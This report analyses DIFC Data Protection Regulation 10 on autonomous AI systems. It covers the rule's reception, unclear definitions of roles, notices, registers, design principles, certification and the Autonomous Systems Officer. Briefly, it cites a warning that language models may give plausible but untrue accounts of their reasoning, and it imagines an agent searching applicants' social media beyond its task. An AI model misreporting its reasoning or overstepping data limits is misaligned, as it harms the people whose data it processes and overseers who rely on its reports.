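# How lawyers, industry and academics have received DIFC Regulation 10 on autonomous systems

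## What Regulation 10 is and how it was welcomed in 2023

The Dubai International Financial Centre (DIFC) is a financial free zone, a district of Dubai with its own civil and commercial laws, separate from those of the rest of the United Arab Emirates (UAE). It dates from 2004 and had more than 8,000 registered companies by December 2025, according to the Government of Dubai Media Office. The zone has had a data protection law since its first year. The current one, DIFC Data Protection Law No. 5 of 2020 (the DP Law), took effect on 1 July 2020. The DIFC says the law borrows from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the California Consumer Privacy Act.

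Like the GDPR, the DP Law has three roles. The data subject is the person the information is about. The controller is the company or person who decides why and how to process that information. Processing includes collecting, storing, analysing and passing it on. The processor does this on the controller's behalf, as a payroll contractor does. "Personal data" is a broad term, and the DIFC's web page *Commissioner of Data Protection* includes photographs and, in some contexts, IP addresses. The Commissioner of Data Protection supervises and enforces the law. The President of the DIFC appoints the Commissioner, according to Linklaters' *Data Protected*. In 2023 the Commissioner was Jacques Visser, who was also Chief Legal Officer of DIFC Authority, the body that issues regulations under the law.

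One of those regulations, Regulation 10, covers personal data that passes through a "System", meaning AI or any other machine that works with some autonomy and produces output from the data. The text, which AGORA's *DIFC Data Protection Regulations, Regulation 10* (2023) reproduces, puts most duties on the Deployer, who authorises or benefits from a System, and the Operator, who runs it for the Deployer. They must tell users at the outset what the System does with personal data and why, and must produce evidence and a register of uses on request. The System's design must be ethical, fair, transparent, secure and accountable. Nobody may commercially use a System that can set its own purposes outside human-defined limits. A stricter ban covers High Risk Processing Activities, the DP Law's category for processing that carries greater risk to individuals. It applies until the Commissioner has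 set audit and certification requirements, the System meets them, and the Deployer or Operator has appointed an Autonomous Systems Officer.

DIFC Authority put the draft out for comment from 18 April to 17 May 2023, according to Digital Policy Alert. It presented the proposal modestly in its consultation paper, *Amended Data Protection Regulations* (2023), calling Regulation 10 "a small but important first step", putting the word "regulating" in inverted commas, and asking whether data protection principles were a reasonable place to start. The final version added definitions of System, Deployer, Operator and Provider (the developer), as Pinsent Masons noted in *DIFC sets out AI requirements in updated data protection regulations*. It came into force on 1 September 2023. The DIFC's Director of Data Protection announced it on LinkedIn the same day, according to DataGuidance's short news item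 *DIFC*. The DIFC issued a press release on 7 September.

### The praise, and who gave it

By September the DIFC was calling this small first step "ground-breaking", in a press release that Mondo Visione's *DIFC Enacts Amended Data Protection Regulations* (2023) carries in full. International law firms soon sent notes to clients. Clyde & Co's *DIFC enacts landmark regulation for autonomous and semi-autonomous systems* (2023) uses the strongest word, "landmark", but its text is more restrained than its title. It explains the notice, the register, the design concepts and the possible fines, and gives little reason beyond the rule's early date to call it a landmark.

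Baker Botts, in *DIFC Addresses Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Data Processing Through New Amendments*, called Regulation 10 arguably the most innovative of the 2023 amendments. The others it listed were more routine, covering breach reporting, electronic marketing and the Commissioner's powers over deceptive practices. Baker McKenzie, in *The law addresses for the first time the processing of personal data* (2023), called Regulation 10 the "most significant" amendment, on the ground that nobody in the Middle East had enacted a regulation of this type before. Alexandra Bertz of Pinsent Masons picked out a different change as particularly important to many DIFC companies, a waiver that spares most businesses with fewer than 50 people from keeping records of their processing.

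Clyde & Co and Baker Botts found one merit in Regulation 10 besides its timing. Both wrote that the DIFC, unlike lawmakers elsewhere, had not tried to regulate the content of algorithms and had only set boundaries for the organisations that use them. They took this contrast, in very similar words, from the DIFC Authority's consultation paper. The contrast is overstated, because Regulation 10 does regulate the content of algorithms to some extent. It obliges Deployers and Operators to show, on request, evidence of any algorithm that makes a System seek human intervention when its processing may have a discriminatory effect, and it requires designers to avoid or mitigate bias.

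The fullest case for the rule appeared in an op-ed in the Khaleej Times, a Dubai newspaper, by a senior associate at KARM Legal Consultants. The writer praised a "permissive, certification-based regime" under which firms need no licence or registration. The writer argued that people would trust AI systems more and so consent more readily to the use of their data, which would lead AI businesses to prefer the DIFC. The op-ed gives no evidence for these effects. "Permissive" also describes the rule's treatment of everyday uses of AI better than its treatment of high-risk ones, which it forbids until certification requirements exist.

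Most of these commentators sell services or software, and they gain when clients believe that a new rule matters. Clyde & Co ends its note with a list of services that includes audits, impact assessments and support in disputes. Baker Botts and Baker McKenzie invite readers to get in touch. Compliance consultancies publish similar material, such as Waystone's *A Guide to AI Regulation in the DIFC*, which explains the rule to firms that may need help with it. In *10 Moments That Shaped the Year*, DataGuidance promotes its research platform as integrated with an AI assistant from OneTrust, which sells privacy-management software. None of the four firms objected to any clause, but a law firm that must deal with the Commissioner on behalf of clients has little reason to say publicly that the rule is badly drafted. The client notes are useful as summaries, but their judgements of the rule carry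 little weight.

### First at what?

The DIFC said that Regulation 10 was the first regulation enacted in the Middle East, Africa and South Asia (MEASA) on processing personal data through autonomous and semi-autonomous systems.

Older laws in the region already touched on the subject. Kenya's Data Protection Act of 2019 includes rights over automated decisions, although, as *State of NLP in Kenya* (2024) notes, it is not explicit about AI. Similarly, Article 38 of the DIFC's own 2020 DP Law protects people against fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious consequences and lets them demand a manual review, as the law firm HSF Kramer explains. Dubai also passed a law on driverless vehicles in 2023, but it governs cars on roads.

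Regulation 10 added duties written specifically for AI systems. They apply even when a System makes no decisions about people, so they cover a tool that only drafts letters from customer files. In that narrow sense, the claim looks sound. Ashurst's *UAE*, a guide to the country's approach to AI, gives the claim some support, but only for the UAE. Apart from a few measures described earlier in the guide, it treats the DIFC amendments as the only specific regulatory controls on AI systems there. No survey in the commentary settles the question for the rest of the region, which runs from Morocco to Bangladesh.

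Much of the apparent agreement is repetition. ThePrint, an Indian news site, ran the DIFC's sentences almost word for word. Gokulan's Gulf News report, *Dubai's DIFC tightens data protection for AI networks*, and LexisNexis' legal news item, *Dubai*, both called the regulations the region's first without attributing the claim. Baker McKenzie and the Khaleej Times op-ed also stated it as fact, without comparing the rule with any other country's law. Clyde & Co and Baker Botts were more careful and wrote "among the first" and "one of the first", though neither named an earlier example. Two errors suggest that some of this commentary was written quickly. Baker Botts spelled out MEASA as the Middle East, Africa and Southeast Asia, instead of South Asia, and both it and Baker McKenzie described the changes as amendments to the DP Law, when the DIFC had amended the regulations under that law.

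The DIFC later dropped the regional limit. In 2024 it entered Regulation 10 for the innovation prize of the Global Privacy Assembly, the international body of data protection authorities. DIFC's *GPA Global Privacy and Data Protection Awards 2024 Entry Form* (2024) calls the rule "the first of its kind" to address personal data in AI systems. This wider claim is harder to defend, because China's binding rules on synthetic media took effect in January 2023 and those on generative AI that August. *The AI Pentad, the CHARME2D Model* (2025), a comparison of national AI regulation, includes both. The claim holds only if "its kind" means a rule inside a data protection regime.

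The entry is the regulator's description of itself. Lori Baker, the DIFC's Director of Data Protection, completed the form. She had also driven the drafting of the rule, according to *Lori Baker, CIPP/E, CIPT, FIP*, a profile on the website of the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP). Spain's data protection agency won the prize, according to the Global Privacy Assembly's *GPA Global and Privacy Awards 2024 Winners*. However, the Assembly chose Dubai and the DIFC to host its 2026 meeting, which Zawya reported as a vote of confidence in the Commissioner's Office's ability to run the event.

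### Plug and play

The DIFC's other main argument was interoperability. A bank with offices in New York, London and Dubai faces a growing number of AI principles from governments and international bodies, and designing a separate system for each set would be wasteful.

Under the DIFC's solution, the bank first chooses an outside framework, such as that of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and builds its System on it. When the bank uses the System in the DIFC, its notice to users must name the codes, certifications or principles behind the design. Regulation 10 gives as examples those of NIST, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), UNESCO and the Dubai Digital Authority, along with guidelines from the UAE's financial regulators. The Commissioner may designate others. The bank can therefore name NIST instead of starting again from a framework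 specific to Dubai, an approach the DIFC calls "plug and play". In the awards entry, the DIFC added that the choice must be "within reason" and that the Commissioner may ask for consultation first.

The text does less than the slogan suggests. The clause on outside principles only requires disclosing them. Nothing in Regulation 10 treats compliance with NIST's framework, or anybody else's, as compliance with the DIFC's rule, so the bank must still satisfy the five design concepts, write the notice and keep the register. Regulation 10 also cannot oblige a regulator in London or New York to accept a System because it satisfied the Commissioner in Dubai. The bank does save some design work, since the five concepts are general enough for a serious outside framework to cover much of what they require.

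Few commentators examined any of this. ThePrint and LexisNexis reproduced the "plug and play" passage, and Gokulan paraphrased it. Mayer Brown's *AI Regulation in the DIFC* (2026) refers to "interoperable concepts", but the phrase there means that the rule draws its ideas from OECD guidelines and from British and European data protection law. That resemblance helps a compliance officer who already knows the GDPR, but it does not establish that one framework can substitute for another. The DIFC was still presenting its data protection regime, including Regulation 10, as a "bridge" for companies working across borders, according to MENA Tech's *DIFC backs international data-sharing standards for AI* (2025).

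### The advisory committee

In its awards entry, the DIFC also wrote that it had set up an advisory committee whose members included experts from other data protection authorities, the Centre for Information Policy Leadership (CIPL), the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) and the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP). CIPL and FPF are think tanks that get much of their funding from companies. The IAPP is a membership body that trains and certifies privacy staff.

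The committee's job was to recommend improvements to the regulation and its guidance. The DIFC gave the example of the committee's work on a governance framework and a certification process for high-risk Systems. It also expected the committee to help write the job description of the Autonomous Systems Officer. Such a body was not unusual, since Article 47 of the DP Law provides for an advisory committee.

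The committee's membership shows that a small regulator could get the attention of people who work on these questions internationally, but it is poor evidence that their organisations support the rule. The DIFC named institutions but no individuals, and quoted no opinion from any of them. Some members may have joined to improve the text rather than because they approved of it. When the IAPP (2023) reported on the draft that April, it listed the topics and the deadline but gave no opinion. The IAPP also lists Baker as a member of its own Certification Advisory Board for 2024 to 2026. Such ties are ordinary in a small profession, but they make the committee a poor substitute for independent review.

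### What academics have written

Few academics have published on Regulation 10. *AI Governance in the GCC States* (Albous, Al-Jayyousi and Stephens, 2025), which compares the national AI strategies of the six Gulf monarchies, gives it one short paragraph. The paper calls the rule a "landmark development" and repeats the "first in MEASA" claim in language close to the press release. Its table of AI-related provisions in existing Gulf laws lists only two federal laws for the UAE and omits Regulation 10. This is a pity, because the paper's main finding is that Gulf governments favour "soft regulation", meaning ethical principles without binding force, and Regulation 10 is a binding exception that might have tested that finding. The paper does rate the DIFC's data protection rules as the closest in the Gulf to the GDPR in stringency, but that rating covers the regime as a whole.

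Other scholars leave out Regulation 10 because it belongs to a free zone. *The AI Pentad, the CHARME2D Model* assesses only national, federal and supranational law, and expressly excludes the UAE's financial free zones. Abdou (2025), in *Custodian of Autonomous AI Systems in the UAE*, asks who should pay when an AI system causes harm, and writes that no UAE law specifically regulates AI. Abdou draws on a federal decree on electronic transactions and Dubai's law on driverless vehicles for a legal definition. The article concerns the UAE's civil code, so it could easily leave aside a free zone with its own civil laws.

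The early praise finds some indirect support in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026), which catalogues provisions relevant to general-purpose AI in places that host no developer of the most advanced models. Most of these jurisdictions address the same areas of governance, but they differ in legal force, and only 22 percent of the provisions sit in binding law. Regulation 10 is binding, which makes it fairly uncommon by this comparison. The comparison is loose because Regulation 10 deals with personal data in any System and does not single out general-purpose AI. The 22 percent figure also measures only legal force, not how well such duties work.

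## Who and what the rule covers, and where its wording is unclear

The definition of a "System" includes machines that can set their own purposes for processing personal data, as well as those that follow purposes set by people. The official text, DIFC's *Data Protection Regulations* (2023), has twelve guidance footnotes explaining what the drafters meant. Some important limits and extensions of the rule appear only in these footnotes, which AGORA's copy omits.

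### What counts as a System

The drafters adapted the definition from OECD guidelines and the draft EU AI Act. The OECD's 2019 definition, then current, covered machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for human-defined objectives. The DIFC definition covers only systems that can process personal data, but it also includes systems that set their own purposes. The OECD dropped "human-defined" from its definition in November 2023, two months after Regulation 10 took effect.

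A chat assistant that answers customers' questions about their accounts is clearly a System, because it reads their data and nobody writes its replies in advance.

It is unclear whether Regulation 10 covers a machine-learning model that scores loan applicants, because it does not define "autonomous" or "semi-autonomous". A footnote excludes "purely automated systems", meaning those that have no autonomy and that humans control deterministically. A spreadsheet that adds ten points for a steady job and subtracts twenty for a missed payment is therefore outside the rule. A machine-learning model also gives the same applicant the same score every time, but its weights came from training and no person chose them. Clyde & Co read the definition as including predictive systems that need minimal human input, which would include the model, and a bank would be wise to assume the same. If that reading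 is wrong, applicants still have the DP Law's protection against fully automated decisions. However, Baker McKenzie's *Artificial Intelligence, Profiling and Automated Decision Making* (2024) lists exceptions to that protection, including one for decisions necessary for entering into a contract, which a lender might well rely on.

The footnotes extend the rule furthest for virtual personas. The drafters expected "personal data" to include a persona that identifies someone, such as an avatar in the metaverse (Clyde & Co's example). They also wrote that if a System resembles a real person's appearance or behaviour, using it counts as processing that person's data, even if the resemblance is accidental and the System handles no other personal data. A bank whose on-screen assistant happens to look like a particular actor would be processing the actor's data. The footnote does not explain how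 close the resemblance must be, or how the bank should discover it. Mayer Brown softened the point, writing that such use "may" be processing where the footnote uses "will".

### Where a System's purposes may come from

A System in commercial use may process personal data only for three kinds of purpose. The first is a purpose that people define, as when a bank tells a model to estimate the chance of default. The second is a purpose that people approve, which presumably covers a manager agreeing to a new use for the data that the System suggested. The third is a purpose that the System defines itself, within principles and constraints that people have set.

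The second source is the least clear. The term "human-approved" appears in the clause on permitted purposes, but not in the definition of a System or the list of what a notice to users must contain. The footnotes mention only human-defined and self-defined purposes. A firm cannot tell from this whether one approval covers all later uses, or whether it must describe an approved purpose to users as if a human had defined it.

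When a System defines its own purposes, the footnotes require an exhaustive set of detailed principles, "hard coded" so that the System cannot change them. This suits conventional software, but companies steer language models largely through training and written instructions, which a model can misread or fail to follow. A bank could come closer to meeting the requirement by putting the limits outside the model, for example in ordinary code that blocks the model's access to a database.

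The clause also controls purposes but not methods. This matters for agentic AI, which plans and carries out tasks itself. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) point out in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that the human user sets the goal while the AI chooses how to reach it. An agent that a bank told to assess an applicant could satisfy the clause and still search the applicant's social media posts. To rule that out, the bank would have to rely on the DP Law's general principles, which Regulation 10 requires Deployers and Operators to follow.

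### Deployers and the problem of control

The April 2023 draft put its duties on controllers and processors, while the final version put them on Deployers and Operators. Clyde & Co, drawing on the DIFC's own footnote, explained that the wording changed because "control" over personal data may not be established when a firm uses a System. Regulation 10 treats the Deployer as the controller and the Operator as the processor, so a firm cannot argue that a System which sets its own purposes has no controller.

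The danger may have been smaller than the drafters thought. Reed and colleagues argue that under UK and European law a controller is already answerable for what its AI does, because choosing to use the AI is itself a decision about the purposes and means of processing. One of their examples is the Dutch tax authority, whose automated scoring marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters. The Dutch data protection regulator rejected the authority's argument that no human had personally decided to discriminate.

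The paper does not discuss the DIFC, but its argument probably applies there too, because the DP Law is largely based on the UK version of the GDPR, according to DIFC's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Even without the new roles, a DIFC bank that chose to score its customers with AI would have had trouble denying that it was the controller.

The new roles extend the rule to people who decide very little. A Deployer includes anyone who receives the benefit of a System's output, whether or not they run the System or choose its purposes. Suppose a fund manager buys a report on a company's directors from a consultancy that used an AI tool to write it. The fund manager benefits from the tool's output, so on a literal reading the fund manager is a Deployer, and the controller of processing it cannot see. The DP Law's exemption for purely personal or household activity protects private individuals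 from this result, but not businesses.

The drafters justified making the Deployer answerable by comparing a System to an employee, whom a firm trains and then answers for. Reed and colleagues think this comparison is too simple for agentic AI. They consider such systems less predictable than employees and unable to give reliable reasons for what they did. Their objection casts doubt on the footnote's expectation that the Deployer can make sure a System "always" stays within its limits, but it does not make the Deployer the wrong party to hold responsible.

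### A bank buys a credit-scoring model

If a bank in the DIFC buys a credit-scoring model from a vendor, the bank is the Deployer because it decides to use the model and benefits from the scores. The vendor's role is less obvious. Waystone would call the vendor the Operator because it is a third party supplying an AI system. The Riffle's *DIFC Data Protection Regulation 10*, a newsletter summary of a briefing by the consultancy 10 Leaves, suggests the vendor is the Provider, a company that develops or commissions a system for sale.

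Both labels can be right, because the regulation defines an Operator as "a Provider that operates or supervises a System" for a Deployer and on its direction. If the vendor keeps the model on its own servers and the bank sends it applicants' details, the vendor is both a Provider and an Operator. If the vendor hands over the software and the bank runs it, the vendor is only a Provider, and Waystone's label is wrong. If the bank runs the software but the vendor checks the model's accuracy and retrains it every quarter, the vendor may be supervising the System, but the regulation does not define supervision. Clyde & Co described Operators as technical service providers that develop Systems on a Deployer's instructions, but under the regulation's text, development alone does not make anyone an Operator.

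The vendor's duties depend on whether it is an Operator or only a Provider. The duties to give notice, produce evidence and supply a register fall on "a Deployer or an Operator". The "or" leaves the division of work unclear, so a vendor that is an Operator either shares these duties or at least may have to perform them if the bank does not. A vendor that is only a Provider has none of them. It may not offer a non-compliant System for commercial use, but this ban binds it only if the DP Law applies to it. The DIFC says the law covers companies incorporated in the zone and outsiders that process personal data there under continuing arrangements. A London vendor that delivers software and never handles the applicants' data may therefore be outside the rule.

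The bank must then get what it needs by contract. The drafters foresaw this and expected Deployers to buy only from developers that could give them "contractual comfort" that a System complies. A large bank can insist on such terms, but a small firm buying a standard product from a big technology company probably cannot.

An applicant whom the model wrongly turns down would normally pursue the bank, whatever the vendor's role. This is because controllers are liable for damage caused by unlawful processing, while a processor is liable only if it broke its own duties or went outside its instructions.

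The definitions also leave two gaps. The first is an outsourcing company that runs somebody else's model for the bank. It did not develop the model or have it developed, so it is not a Provider and, on a literal reading, cannot be an Operator, though it would still be an ordinary processor under the DP Law. The second is a vendor that trained its model on past borrowers' records before it had any customers, because Regulation 10 requires only Deployers and Operators to follow the DP Law's general principles when they use personal data to train a System. The DIFC's 2024 awards entry referred to a "Deployer, Operator or Provider in its capacity as a Controller". This suggests the vendor would be responsible for the training data as an ordinary controller, which is sensible, but the duty would come from the DP Law, not from the roles in Regulation 10.

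### The notice to users

The notice to users must describe the System's purposes, the outside codes behind it, the safeguards in its design, its output and how the firm uses that output, and the limits on any purposes the System can set for itself. It must also explain how the System affects people's rights, for example if the technology makes it hard to erase their data.

The regulation does not define "users". In the bank's case the user is arguably the loan officer who looks up the score, since the applicant only fills in a form and never sees the System. On that reading, the bank could comply by notifying only its own staff. But the footnote on this clause shows that the drafters meant the notice to help people whose data the AI processes judge the risks and decide whether to object. Pinsent Masons also described it as a notice to data subjects. The bank should therefore give the notice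 to applicants.

As proof, the bank could keep each dated version of the notice and a record of when each applicant saw it. It would also need documents to support the notice's claims. The Commissioner may treat a misleading notice, or a false claim to follow a code or standard, as a deceptive practice, and the clause on such practices names Regulation 10. A bank that cites NIST's framework should be able to show what it did to follow it. The notice must also be "comprehensive, true and plain", but a comprehensive notice about a complicated System is hard to keep plain.

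### Evidence and the register

Firms must produce evidence of algorithms that call in a human over discriminatory effects, access by the authorities in criminal matters, or possible breaches of the rules on digital marketing and consent. It is unclear whether every System must have such algorithms or whether firms need only disclose those they have. The clause on discrimination covers "any" such algorithm, which suggests disclosure, but the other two clauses refer to "an algorithm or algorithms", which suggests that they must exist. Waystone and Mayer Brown both list the requirements but do not address this question.

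On discrimination, the bank could show the rule that sends certain applications to a loan officer, and a log of those referrals and the officer's decisions. It must also assess the risk of bias and of High Risk Processing. Credit scoring is probably High Risk Processing, since the DP Law's definition, according to Latham & Watkins (2020), includes extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to decisions that significantly affect them.

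The register includes what the firm uses its Systems for, why that use is necessary and proportionate, who else receives the data and where those recipients are. Waystone compares it to the record of processing activities that the DP Law already requires. The comparison is helpful but misses that a firm shows the ordinary record to the Commissioner, whereas it must give the register to "any relevant party", which the regulation doesn't define. The waiver for firms with fewer than 50 people also covers only the ordinary record, so a five-person advisory firm that runs client files through an AI assistant may need a register even if it needs no record.

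Firms may redact their evidence to protect intellectual property, as long as the Commissioner can see the full version, but this permission does not cover the register. Since the register includes contractual obligations and the names of business partners, firms have reason to care who counts as "relevant". Otherwise, keeping the register is the easiest duty to prove, because the register itself is evidence of compliance.

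### The design principles

Compliance is hardest to prove for the five design concepts. The "ethical" one requires that a System's decisions and data lineage (the record of where its data came from) "should be unbiased and mitigated". The drafters presumably meant that firms should mitigate bias, but the concept then differs little from fairness.

Under the regulation, fairness means treating everyone "equally and fairly", regardless of race, gender or other "specifically subjective factors", which is an odd way to describe race and gender. A credit model treats people differently according to risk, so a bank using one needs to know which differences in treatment are unfair. It could approve the same share of men and women, or apply the same risk threshold to both. If men and women default at different rates, the two approaches usually give different results. The regulation doesn't specify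 a measure of fairness, so the most the bank can do is choose one, test the model against it and record the reasons for its choice.

For transparency, the bank could give a refused applicant the main reasons in plain language, along with records showing that the score was based on those reasons. It should not let a chat assistant supply the explanation. Reed and colleagues warn that a language model's account of its own reasoning may be plausible but untrue.

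No firm can meet the security concept, because it requires that a System "must" prevent data breaches. Penetration tests and access logs can show that a bank took care, but not that no breach will happen. Accountability is more practical, and the regulation suggests internal controls and regular outside audits. Named managers, minutes and audit reports would serve as evidence. But close monitoring also produces records that a regulator can use against the firm, and Reed and colleagues think this leads firms to prefer ignorance. Regulation 10 partly counters this incentive by making firms produce evidence on request.

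### Little criticism, and partial guidance

Almost nobody has criticised these definitions in print. Clyde & Co, Mayer Brown, Waystone and Pinsent Masons restate them without objection, and The Riffle praises the three roles for bringing "clarity". The ambiguities described above come from the text and from differences between its summaries, not from commentators' complaints. The DIFC itself seems to have thought that firms needed help. The event page for its Innovation Hub's *Reg 10 Accelerator Workshop* describes the advisory committee as working to make the requirements "tangible and easy to understand".

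The footnotes are the Commissioner's clearest guidance on scope and roles. They make clear why the roles exist and whom the notice should protect, but they contain no worked example of a purchase from a vendor. In the 2023 consultation, DIFC Authority proposed guidance made up of use cases and case studies, which would help most here. The Commissioner's general FAQs define controllers and processors but have no question on Regulation 10. Where the Commissioner has issued no guidance, they refer readers to the UK regulator's, which does not cover Deployers because UK data protection law has no such role. Regulation 10 also has its own separate guidance, with FAQs. Waystone found the DIFC's guides helpful but still expected another document to clarify the requirements. The amendments proposed in June 2026 would adjust the notices and add safety to the design concepts, but Hadef & Partners (2026)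 note that they would not change how responsibility is divided between Deployers and Operators.

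## Certification, the Autonomous Systems Officer and the cost of compliance

If a DIFC bank's credit-scoring model counts as high risk, Regulation 10 requires more than a notice and a register. The bank cannot use the model commercially until four conditions are met, including certification and the appointment of an Autonomous Systems Officer (ASO). These conditions are the strictest part of the rule and probably the most expensive, and several published summaries misstate them.

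### What counts as high risk

The DP Law's definition of High Risk Processing Activities has four parts. Malik (2026), in *DIFC Regulation 10*, lists them for readers of the blog of Vanta, a compliance-software company. Processing is high risk if it does any of these things:

- It adopts new or different technologies or methods that materially increase the risk to people's security or rights, or that make those rights harder to exercise.
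- It involves a considerable amount of personal data and is likely to put people at high risk, for example because the data is sensitive.
- It evaluates people systematically and extensively by automated means, and leads to decisions with legal or similarly serious effects.
- It involves a material amount of special category data, such as health, biometric or criminal records.

Malik implies that any of the four kinds of high-risk processing can trigger the need for a certificate and an ASO. In the text that AGORA reproduces, however, the ban applies only to sub-clause (a) of the definition, which covers new technology. Clyde & Co singled out that sub-clause when it explained the ban in 2023, but the later guides by Waystone, Mayer Brown and Malik do not mention the limit. For example, although a clinic that holds thousands of health records is doing high-risk processing under the DP Law,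 the regulation's wording requires a certificate for its AI booking tool only if the tool also meets the new-technology test.

That test may still be easy to meet. The regulation does not specify whether a technology must be new to the world or only to the firm. Statistical credit scoring is decades old, but a bank that replaces its loan officers with a model has adopted a different method. Waystone considers AI novel enough to make a data protection impact assessment, a written study of the risks to individuals, mandatory. It is also enough that the technology makes people's rights harder to exercise. For instance, it may be impractical to erase one customer's details from a language model trained on customer emails. A cautious lawyer could conclude that the ban covers many ordinary AI tools.

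### The four conditions

Regulation 10.3.3 allows commercial use of a System for this kind of processing only if the Commissioner has established audit and certification requirements and the System complies with them. The System must also process personal data solely for purposes that people have defined or approved, and the Deployer or Operator must have appointed an ASO.

Waystone and The Riffle reduce the extra duties to certification and an ASO, so readers can easily miss the condition on purposes. A System under this ban may not set its own purposes, even within human limits, as other Systems may. Suppose a bank's fraud-detection agent starts using customers' travel records to predict who will default on a loan. A person has to approve that new purpose, even if the agent stayed within every constraint the bank gave it.

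Mayer Brown includes the condition on purposes but omits the one about complying with the Commissioner's requirements, and it joins the remaining three with "or" where the regulation has "and". This is probably a slip, since the firm says elsewhere in the same note that all Systems must meet the certification requirements that apply to them, but a client who took the list literally could appoint an ASO and launch an uncertified model.

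The regulation does not define "commercial use" either. Malik counts employee monitoring and automated hiring among high-risk commercial activities. On that view, commercial use does not require selling anything, so a System that only a firm's human resources department uses could need a certificate.

### A ban that nobody could satisfy

The Commissioner published the certification requirements in September 2024, a year after Regulation 10 took effect, according to Waystone's *Regulatory Update Middle East, September 2024* (2024). During that year no firm could meet the first condition, so nobody could lawfully use even a safe System commercially for the processing that the ban covers. Regulation 10 makes no exception for Systems already in use, so on a literal reading, a bank that had been running such a System since 2021 had to switch it off.

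Firms still had some lawful options. They could use Systems whose processing fell outside the new-technology test, if they met the rule's ordinary duties. They could probably develop and test a high-risk System without using it commercially. They could also leave the decision to people or to a fixed table of points, which is not a System.

No commentator seems to have told clients in print that they might have to stop using a System. Clyde & Co restated the condition accurately. Pinsent Masons wrote that the updated regulations "specifically limit" the use of AI for high-risk processing, which understates a ban that companies could do nothing to lift. The omission is surprising, because this was the clause most likely to disrupt a client's business. Perhaps few companies then had Systems that clearly fell under it, or perhaps lawyers did not expect the Commissioner to enforce a condition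 that only the Commissioner could fulfil.

After the framework was published in September 2024, firms still needed an outside body to certify their Systems, and for part of the period that followed there was apparently none. Waystone told firms in a later guide, written when enforcement was still months away, to prepare for certification "once accreditation bodies are established". In January 2026, Mayer Brown still expected the Commissioner to issue the high-risk certification requirements during 2026, and did not mention the framework published 16 months earlier.

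The DIFC softened the effect by telling firms it planned to begin enforcement in early 2026. This made a fine unlikely before then, but it did not make the processing lawful. Under Regulation 10, a person badly affected by a high-risk System in 2024 could still complain to the Commissioner about the outcome.

### How certification works

The draft of DIFC's *Data Protection Law* (DP Law) already had articles on certification schemes and certification bodies. As Waystone describes it, the 2024 framework applies certification to AI in two stages. A company first applies to the Commissioner to become an Accredited Certification Body, and the Commissioner reviews it against set criteria. Once accredited, it can examine and certify the Systems of firms that apply to it. The Commissioner therefore supervises the certification bodies and does not have to inspect every System, which suits a small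 regulator.

The criteria for certifiers include independence, expertise in what they certify, and transparent procedures for complaints and disputes, according to GCC LexAI's *DIFC Regulation 10*, an AI-generated summary of the framework. The System must meet audit criteria, and the firms behind it must follow the principles in a set of programme requirements. Waystone adds that a firm needs an internal governance framework for its AI and other technical and organisational measures.

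These summaries are too general for a bank to tell whether its model would pass. For instance, they do not state how large a difference in approval rates between men and women a certifier would accept. The regulation does not specify how to measure fairness, so a certifier may have to choose a measure or accept the bank's. Two competent certifiers could therefore reach different conclusions about the same model.

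Each certificate covers one System, because the regulation requires "the System" to comply. This is sensible because a bank may have a carefully tested mortgage model and a poorly tested hiring tool, and a certificate for the whole bank would hide the difference. Malik contrasts this with ISO/IEC 42001, a voluntary international standard for certifying how an organisation manages AI. A bank with an ISO certificate would still need a separate DIFC certificate for each high-risk System.

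The drawback is that the work grows with the number of Systems. It may also recur, for example for a vendor that updates its model every quarter, because Regulation 10 does not explain when a retrained model becomes a different System that needs a new certificate.

It is also unclear whether ten banks that buy the same model could share one certificate. The framework is open to providers as well as users, so a vendor can presumably apply. But the risk depends partly on how each bank uses the scores. One bank might send every refusal to a loan officer, while another might refuse people automatically. A vendor's certificate could reasonably cover the model's design, but it would provide little assurance about the second bank's decision to refuse people without a loan officer's review.

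### Who can issue a certificate

In November 2025, Pinsent Masons' *A closer look at Regulation 10 (including certification requirements)* (2025) described White Label Consultancy, a privacy consultancy, as "currently the only external" certifier approved by the DIFC. The source is an advertisement for a webinar the two firms ran together. The word "external" suggests that the DIFC may also have been able to certify Systems itself, but the advertisement does not explain this.

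By September 2026 the DIFC had accredited at least one more certification body, Middle East Privacy, according to Malik. That makes two if White Label Consultancy has kept its approval. There may be others, since neither source gives a full list for 2026.

Having only one outside certifier a few weeks before enforcement was a poor start. Every firm that needed an outside certificate had to use the same consultancy, which had no outside competitor to keep its prices down. If several banks had applied in December, some would probably have had to wait, and the ban would have applied to their Systems in the meantime. Firms can now choose between two certifiers, but that is still few if the new-technology test covers as many tools as it seems to.

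Independence is a more serious concern. Middle East Privacy also supplies outsourced ASOs, which Malik's post promotes alongside Vanta's software. If a bank hired its ASO from Middle East Privacy and then asked the company to certify its model, the company would be judging a System that its own officer oversees, and could lose a client by refusing certification. Malik does not claim that Middle East Privacy certifies Systems for which it provides the ASO, and the framework's independence criterion may well prevent it. The bank could also use the other outside certifier, White Label Consultancy, so having two certifiers improves independence as well as price.

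### The Autonomous Systems Officer

Regulation 10 requires the ASO to have the same or substantially similar competencies, status, role and tasks as a data protection officer (DPO), who independently oversees a firm's compliance with the DP Law. Mayer Brown lists the main tasks as governance, impact assessments, reviewing risks with senior management and recommending improvements. Malik adds monitoring how the Systems process data.

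For the credit-scoring model, the ASO might check each month whether the model had begun to refuse more applicants from one group, ask the vendor why, and report the answer to the bank's management. The ASO would also be the obvious person to deal with the certifier. None of the guides explains whether the ASO could order the bank to switch the model off. If the role follows that of a DPO, the ASO would probably advise and monitor, and management would still make the decision.

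The DIFC was slow to settle the details of the officer's role. The job description was still unwritten when it submitted its 2024 awards entry, Global Privacy Assembly's *B3. Dubai International Financial Centre* (2024), which called the post "Automated Systems Officer" instead of "Autonomous Systems Officer". Waystone, which was waiting for further guidance, says the DIFC later opened a public survey on what people expected of the role, but does not report any results. Asking the public was sensible, but it would have been more useful before the appointment became compulsory.

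Whether the DPO may also be the ASO matters to almost every firm that needs an ASO. High-risk processing, which triggers the ASO requirement, is also the most common reason a firm must appoint a DPO, according to the DIFC's FAQs. If the two must be different people, a small firm has to pay for both.

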